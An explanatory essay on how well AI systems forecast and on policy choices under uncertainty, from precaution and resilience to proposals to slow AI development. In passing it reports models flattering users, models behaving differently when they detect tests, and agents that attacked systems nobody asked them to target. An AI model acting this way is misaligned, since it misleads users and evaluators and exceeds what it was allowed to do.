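ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about future events. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and its "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In 2024 superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.096, against 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

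Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Those forecasters also worked largely alone, although people forecast better in teams. And some AI systems may just copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

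In *The copier line*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten those market prices by more than luck could explain, given that 527 forecasters were tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on market questions may therefore mean only that both were about as accurate as the market. A forecaster that depends on market prices would be little help in predicting a technology's downstream effects, because those effects seldom have a market price.

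Metaculus's tournaments are a fairer test, because professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. The table shows how a team of the best AI systems scored against the professionals, where a score of zero would mean a tie.

| Season | AI team's score | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
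| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, the AI team gave it about 66%. By 2026 that gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, for the first time.

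These results cover short-term questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. The Metaculus Cup covers the next four months, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench, too, has so far been able to score mostly the questions with the shortest horizons.

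### More capable models, worse forecasts

People who want to foresee a consequence usually need to know its size as well as whether it will happen. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models do worse on some questions about size. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index of general capability. Each model gave five percentiles for a future quantity instead of a single probability. For example, the outcome should have a 90% chance of being below the model's 90th percentile.

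The researchers first used Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival empires. They stopped games partway through, gave the models a written report, and asked them to forecast values such as each empire's wealth and population. The correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to be less accurate. The more capable models detected growth and raised their upper percentiles to match, so those percentiles were much too high when a war or conquest ended the growth.

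To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until the authorities intervened. More capable models again did worse. When the researchers made the growth linear but kept the sudden falls, more capable models did better. The problem therefore seems to require both accelerating growth and a chance of a sudden fall.

A yes-or-no question can hide this failure completely. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 new cases a week and is doubling weekly. Ten more doublings would take it to about a million, but restrictions stop it and the figure ten weeks later is 2,000. Two models had both given a 90% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so they get the same Brier score. But one had put its 90th percentile at 20,000 and the other at 1,000,000. When the outcome falls below a 90th percentile, the usual penalty is a tenth of the difference:

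- 0.1 × (20,000 − 2,000) = 1,800
- 0.1 × (1,000,000 − 2,000) = 99,800

If the epidemic had kept growing, the second model would have done far better, so the result depends on how often growth stops. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in records of COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those cases because a reversal had occurred. Their measles data are stronger evidence because they cover all 1,339 combinations of American state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

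The finding did not hold for influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot less. Telling the models which country the COVID-19 figures came from reversed it, but identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference. In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, but still followed the trend and gave median figures about seven million times too high. The models also had to answer using only the data they were given, without the news searches and aggregation that a full forecasting system uses.

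Merrill and colleagues did not test technology adoption, but it often follows the pattern that caused trouble, with rapid early growth that later levels off. Arrhenius made the opposite mistake when he did not project continued growth in coal use. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill and colleagues work, planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These should show whether full forecasting systems have the same problem.

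### When the model already knows the answer

Researchers could test a model's twenty-year forecasts without waiting twenty years by asking it to forecast from a date in the past, but its training data may include what happened next. If someone asks a current model to imagine that it is 1930 and list the dangers of CFCs, it will probably mention the ozone layer. That answer does not show whether it could have predicted the damage without hindsight. Telling the model to ignore everything learned since 1930 does not remove the knowledge.

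Several early claims that models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters had this flaw. Lee and colleagues describe studies that used events from before the end of the model's training data, and others in which web searches returned articles written after the outcome was known. A partial leak is enough to mislead. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.20, but it has seen the outcomes of 30% of the questions and scores 0.01 on those. Its average is

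0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143

which makes a mediocre forecaster look good. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept tests on past events as conclusive proof that any system matches superforecasters.

Some researchers save a fixed collection of web pages, about 20,000 for each question, before the outcome is known. This keeps a model from finding the outcome through searches, but its training must also have ended before the event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the ideal experiment would use a model with no knowledge of modern events. Researchers could try to build one by training it only on old text, but much less text survives from before 1930 than today's models learn from, so they would be testing a weaker forecaster.

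Even such a model could get a hint from the question. A researcher who asks it whether a new coolant might harm the upper atmosphere has already supplied the connection that people missed in 1930. A fair test would ask about many chemicals, most of them harmless, and many possible effects, and would count the false alarms.

### Predicting experiments and listing harms

Social scientists have tested whether models can predict the effects of an action, which is closer to predicting the consequences of a technology. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) uses 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to some people, chosen at random, and compare their answers with everyone else's. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as people of many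 different backgrounds would, and compared its average answers with and without the message.

The effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90. But a correlation does not show whether the predicted sizes are right. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the effects. It was also less accurate on a further set of large studies, some of which measured what people did instead of what they said.

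*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar success in another field. Models and neuroscientists were shown a real summary of a study and a copy with the result altered. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists about 63%. Choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of the right experiment, but this kind of help could be useful to a forecaster who already suspects a mechanism.

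Studies in which models list the possible harms of a technology have mostly relied on people's opinions of the lists rather than comparing them with measured results. In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca, Pham and colleagues wrote short stories that combined a way an AI system might fail with a group it might affect, and left the harm blank. Crowd workers and a language model filled in the blanks with 4,113 harms for five uses of AI. Their combined list was more varied than either list alone. The researchers judged whether the harms were meaningful and asked nine professionals in interviews whether the method would be useful.

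*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggests possible harms to people while they build AI applications. In a study of 42 such people, those who used the tool became better at identifying harms on their own. This is a useful result, but neither study tracked which harms later occurred. A list of 4,000 harms may well include the five that matter, but a regulator that can afford to investigate only ten needs a way to choose them.

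### What nobody has tested

Deciding whether to allow a technology requires a conditional forecast, and models have been weaker at these. Astral Codex Ten reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought that models were still behind the top superforecasters, and the institute's experts were preparing a better test.

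Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a causal effect. Cities that license driverless taxis might have fewer road deaths afterwards because their roads were safer to begin with. The institute is again using Freeciv, this time to test whether models can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, which nobody can do with a real city. Success in a game with fixed rules would be only modest evidence that models could do the same for a real society.

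AI systems also have no track record of predicting long chains of effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one attempt, in which a system built by the company FutureSearch was asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance. It reasoned that a treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses, win approval in time and appeal to people who regard a cold as trivial, and that someone would have to be able to measure the fall. The last condition affects whether the question can be answered yes, but not how many colds people catch. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and one result will be little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

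Effects without precedent are probably the hardest to predict, because AI forecasters, like good human ones, start from how often similar things have happened. Progress in AI itself has been hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten says that human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. But forecasters overestimated some AI test scores for 2025. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the model then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow.

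### More mechanisms, and more to predict

AI could also improve forecasts by helping scientists discover the mechanisms that forecasts depend on. Some of the necessary knowledge is already published. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, read that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tended to have thick blood, and read elsewhere that fish oil made blood thinner. Researchers on the two topics hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial supported him.

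AI systems can search for such connections much faster than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. In 1984, a system with access to all the relevant work might have connected the clouds over Antarctica with Sato's discovery that chlorine compounds react quickly on surfaces. But in 1970, a system could not have found Lovelock's measurements of CFCs, because he had not made them yet.

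The same acceleration also brings more new products, each with effects to foresee. Suppose that companies introduce ten products a year with a serious hidden harm, and that scientists take 20 years on average to discover each one. Once these rates have settled, the number of such products in use is

10 × 20 = 200

If AI makes both kinds of discovery five times as fast, companies introduce 50 products a year and scientists take four years to discover a harm, so the number is still 200. But if the time to discover a harm only halves, perhaps because some harms take years to appear, the number rises to 50 × 10 = 500. If products also spread faster, more people would be using each one before anyone issued a warning.

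Researchers could look for a trend in the time between a product's wide adoption and the first specific warning about it. But recent delays will look short even if scientists have become no faster, because any harm already found in a product launched two years ago took at most two years to find. A comparison of products from different years should therefore count only harms found within the same period after launch, such as five years. Even then, a rise in the count could mean that scientists are finding harms sooner or that products have become more harmful.

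Forecasts made before a technology is launched would provide clearer evidence. AI systems could list specific effects of each new technology, with probabilities and dates, and an independent body could store the lists and score them years later. It would count false alarms as well as successes, and compare the lists with a simple baseline, such as a warning about every long-lasting chemical. It would also have to record serious effects that were missing from every list. If the share of serious effects that were missed fell over time, with no increase in false alarms, prediction would be improving faster than new technologies were becoming harder to predict. If the share rose even as the models improved, the reverse would be true.

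## How should decisions be made when consequences cannot be foreseen?

A government licensing a chemical, or a company releasing an AI model, usually has to decide before anyone can forecast the effects well. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why waiting does not solve the problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is expensive. Technology assessment is meant to escape this dilemma, now named after Collingridge, by supplying the knowledge earlier. Collingridge doubted that anyone could supply enough of it, so he looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change.

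### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to choose options that would let them discover those mistakes quickly and correct them at low cost. He therefore favoured technologies that come in small units, take little time and capital to build, and do not need special infrastructure. A large nuclear power station does badly on all these counts, because its owners spend billions over many years before they learn how well it works.

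Flexibility has a price. Suppose a city can build one large waste plant for $1 billion, or ten small ones, one a year, for $120 million each. The small plants cost $200 million more in total. But if a serious fault in the design appears after three have opened, the city has spent only $360 million, which is $640 million less than the large plant would have cost. On average, the small plants are cheaper if the chance of such a fault is above

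200 / (200 + 640) ≈ 24%

Someone still has to judge that chance, but they don't need to know what the fault will be. Collingridge's approach therefore needs much less foresight than a full impact forecast.

Trial and error works badly when harm cannot be reversed. CFCs would have stayed in the air for decades even if companies had made them in small factories that were easy to close. Trial and error also requires errors to become visible, and the damage from CFCs stayed hidden for decades. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot reverse that decision either. Anyone can copy the weights, and the company cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous use.

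### The best guess and the least regret

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. The method starts with the plans, whereas analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the plan that suits it best. A computer calculates how each plan would perform in thousands of possible futures, and the analysts look for the conditions under which it fails. They then try to improve the plan, and the people in charge discuss whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

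A small example shows how this can change a decision. A health service is considering an AI tool that reads scans, which may work well or have a hidden flaw. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of dollars. "Regret" is the gap between an option's net benefit and that of the best option in the same future.

| | Tool works | Hidden flaw | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce it everywhere now | 100 | −300 | 300 |
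| Introduce it in stages | 70 | −40 | 40 |
| Do not introduce it | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the service's best guess is a 5% chance of a flaw, introducing the tool everywhere has the highest expected benefit:

- everywhere now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 80
- in stages: 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 40 = 64.5

But introducing the tool in stages has the smallest possible regret. It also has the highest expected benefit if the chance of a flaw is between about 10% and 64%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 50% can therefore agree to introduce it in stages without settling their disagreement. An official who is confident that the chance is only 5% should prefer to introduce the tool everywhere, unless they especially want to avoid large losses.

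The result depends on the numbers in the table, which are also predictions. The loss of 40 assumes that doctors notice the flaw during the first stage. If the flaw took ten years to appear, by which time every hospital had the tool, the loss might be 250. Introducing the tool in stages would then have a largest regret of 250, and the least-regret choice would be not to introduce it at all. The analysts also have to think of the flaw, or at least include a future in which something goes badly wrong, because testing a plan against even 10,000 futures on a computer will not reveal a failure that none of them contains.

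### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where people suspect serious harm but cannot prove it. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. A much stricter version would forbid a technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm.

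The strict version of the precautionary principle requires proof that a technology is harmless before it is used. Nobody can prove that about anything, and doing without a technology can also cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version, taken literally, forbids every option, including a ban. If governments had banned CFCs in 1930, for example, households would have kept using refrigerators filled with toxic coolants.

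The effects of a restriction can be as hard to foresee as those of a technology. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit access to encryption software for fear that criminals would use it to hide their messages. As Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, court rulings and later government decisions ended these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official who considered only how criminals might use encryption would have overlooked most of what the limits affected.

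In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle. He thought people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the extra benefits they would give up, and cannot accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He added that these outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined catastrophe could justify a ban, so applying the principle still requires some judgement about what could happen. CFCs in spray cans met Gardiner's conditions fairly well in 1974, because people could use pump sprays instead. Advanced AI meets them less clearly, because anyone who expects it to cure major diseases would care a lot about giving up that benefit, and people disagree about which AI catastrophes are realistic.

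### Clueless about the long run

Philosophers have asked whether people can know enough about the consequences of any act to be guided by them. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known that sparing her would lead to millions of deaths.

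Ordinary acts probably often have large effects that no one can foresee. Which child a couple conceives depends on exact timing, so an act that delays someone by a few minutes can change who is born. That person then affects the timing of other people's lives, and within a few centuries the population may consist of entirely different people than it would have otherwise. Lenman argued that people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, so they have almost no evidence about whether those effects are good or bad overall. He took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

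The old reply that effects fade with time is true of some effects, but descendants tend to multiply. A better reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out when people compare their options. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would, so he could ignore both possibilities and consider her life.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for what she called simple cluelessness, where people have no reason to expect the hidden effects to favour one option over another. She thought it failed for complex cluelessness, where they have reasons on both sides and do not know how to weigh them. One of her examples was donating to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they may also affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and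 that it would be bad.

Even a slight imbalance in these arguments can reverse the decision. Suppose that a donation will certainly save 1,000 lives, and will also either save or cost a further million lives in the long run. If the probability of the good long-run effect is *p*, the expected number of lives saved is

1,000 + 1,000,000 × (2*p* − 1)

The answer changes from 1,000 to −1,000 when the probability falls from exactly 50% to 49.9%, and nobody can estimate such a probability to a tenth of a percentage point.

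Philosophers have suggested several ways to decide. The donor could settle on a single best estimate of *p* and act on it, although choosing 50.1% over 49.9% would be almost arbitrary. They could instead use a range, say 45% to 55%, which makes the expected result anything from 99,000 lives lost to 101,000 saved. Many decision rules would then permit either choice, which seems too lenient towards someone who lets the children die. Or they could disregard the effects they are clueless about and decide on the others. This gives the answer most people want, but the disregarded effects may be a thousand times as large as the ones considered.

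Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that people should look for acts whose long-run effects are easier to predict. Their main example is reducing the risk of human extinction, because extinction is permanent, while most effects of an act get mixed up with everything else that happens. But it is hard to know which acts reduce the risk. Money for AI safety research may prevent a disaster, or it may make AI reliable enough for companies to build more powerful systems sooner. People on both sides of a disagreement about AI policy often have plausible stories of this kind, so their cluelessness is usually complex.

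### Evidence that arrives late

AI policymakers also have to decide how long to wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge worried about technologies that become hard to change, but rules can become hard to change too. A law written for chatbots may suit AI agents badly, and by the time it has to cover agents, companies and inspectors will have built their procedures around it. An expiry date can make an early law easier to correct, provided legislators do reconsider it. The decision to wait for evidence before making a law depends on a forecast of whether the evidence will come before the harm. If good data on some danger will take two years to collect, waiting adds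 little risk when the danger is at least five years away, but the data will arrive too late if the danger is one year away.

Better monitoring can reveal a technology's effects sooner. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the study of AI's downstream effects as greatly neglected. It recommends field trials that begin with a few closely watched users and expand gradually, as drug trials do. It also recommends "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. For example, researchers might ask two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure and give only one group a chatbot.

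Records of what users say can also give early warning of harms. The Singapore Consensus cites a study of posts on a large ChatGPT discussion forum, where people began to write much more often about emotional dependence on chatbots nearly six months before major news outlets reported the problem. If a harm doubles every three months, six months' notice means finding it at a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached. But a researcher who already knows which harm occurred can easily find early signs of it. To judge how useful the warning would have been at the time, one would also have to count the other topics that became more common on the forum but did not lead to harm.

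Laboratory tests before release are not enough. The Singapore Consensus cites an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests missed how readily the updated model flattered users, and the model encouraged unhealthy behaviour in some of them. Some newer models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

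Monitoring needs fewer predictions than most policies, but still needs some. Someone has to guess which measurements will matter and start taking them early enough to know what is normal, as the British did with ozone at Halley Bay. The harm must also grow slowly enough for people to respond after they notice it. Monitoring would work well for a gradual decline in students' writing, but would be of little use against an attack that does all its damage in a day.

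### Preparing for surprises

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject cost-benefit analysis based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. No comparable record or model exists for AI catastrophes, so the estimates rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

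Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that compromise will work, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI, for example, would let governments watch them more closely, which would help guard against a system that might escape human control. But it would also concentrate power and make thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, with the same weaknesses. They therefore prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

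Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals meet this standard. These include better early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and rules that require companies to report harm. Suppliers can make biological attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the customer used AI. Hospitals, schools and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like these "no regret" policies. These policies still cost money that governments could spend elsewhere, but they don't depend on a particular view of AI's future.

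Their other proposals are less robust, as they acknowledge. They favour releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one, although both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model, so readiness to change course helps only with later releases. Accepting that risk means believing that today's open models are not dangerous enough to matter, or that defences will improve before they become so. People who decline to give a probability are still making this judgement. In the health service example, anyone who introduces the tool everywhere because of its expected benefit is assuming that the chance of a flaw is below about 10%, even if they never mention a number.

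Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, but that slow pace gives little protection from misuse. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic because defenders have made good use of programs that find software flaws far faster than people do, even though these programs have been freely available for years. They admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet. A similar period with much more capable AI could do far more damage.

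Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions would gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The Singapore Consensus puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. This short gap is a good reason to strengthen defences now, but it also leaves less time to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little, even on measures that both sides support.

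The case for resilience therefore still depends on predicting that defenders will be able to keep up with attackers, that governments will pay for the work in time, and that the damage will be small enough for society to recover. The last prediction matters most, because a country can recover from a week without electricity, but resilience is no help after human extinction and little help after a permanent loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities, so they do not plan for one.

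### Slowing the frontier

A slower pace could give people more time to learn about AI's effects while they can still change course. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

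Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not propose to stop training models. He suggests starting with evaluators inside the companies who have the same access as employees, then agreeing on standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter. Today's models show those faults, and he believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

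In November, the follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. It calls for risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, safety conditions for further progress, and a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). If a new generation would otherwise take six months, a 90-day wait would stretch it to about nine and cut the pace by a third. Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

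The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. If the leading company is six months ahead and slows down alone, it can delay a dangerous level of capability by six months at most, because its rival would then get there first. Amodei wants a year or two, which would require rivals to slow down too or the leader to have a longer lead. He therefore combines pacing with limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and that computing power is their main advantage. The six-month limit assumes that the rival can advance without help. If the rival mostly copies the leader's methods, it would slow down as well.

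Governments showed little enthusiasm for a slowdown at first. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but they have not agreed on the pace of AI development.

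Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits, which Amodei himself expects to include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent just 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 600,000 lives. To save as many lives as it cost, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by

- 6 percentage points, if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people
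- 0.0075 percentage points, if it would kill all 8 billion

People who agree about AI's benefits can disagree about whether to slow its development because they have different catastrophes in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any attempt to calculate whether a delay is worthwhile, since nobody knows how much it would change the probabilities of these catastrophes.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. He thinks companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much, and that they have not given evaluators as much access as employees have. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came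 to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose own company builds AI, endorsed Amodei's call. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would limit misuse by customers, but it would not address Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

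Both sides of this dispute depend on forecasts. People who want to slow down must expect dangerous capabilities soon, expect safety researchers to use the extra time well, and expect rivals not to take the lead. They must also trust companies or inspectors to recognise a dangerous model before it does harm. People who want to keep going must expect the dangers to be small or distant, or expect companies to be able to fix them along the way. If their main worry is China, they must also expect a Chinese lead to be worse than the accidents a race might cause.

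Amodei's forecast of a botnet is specific enough to check by September 2027, but the forecast may itself change the outcome. If companies slow down and no such attack occurs, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have helped prevent the attack. Evaluators inside the companies could help determine which by testing, on an isolated network, whether the unreleased models were capable of the attack.
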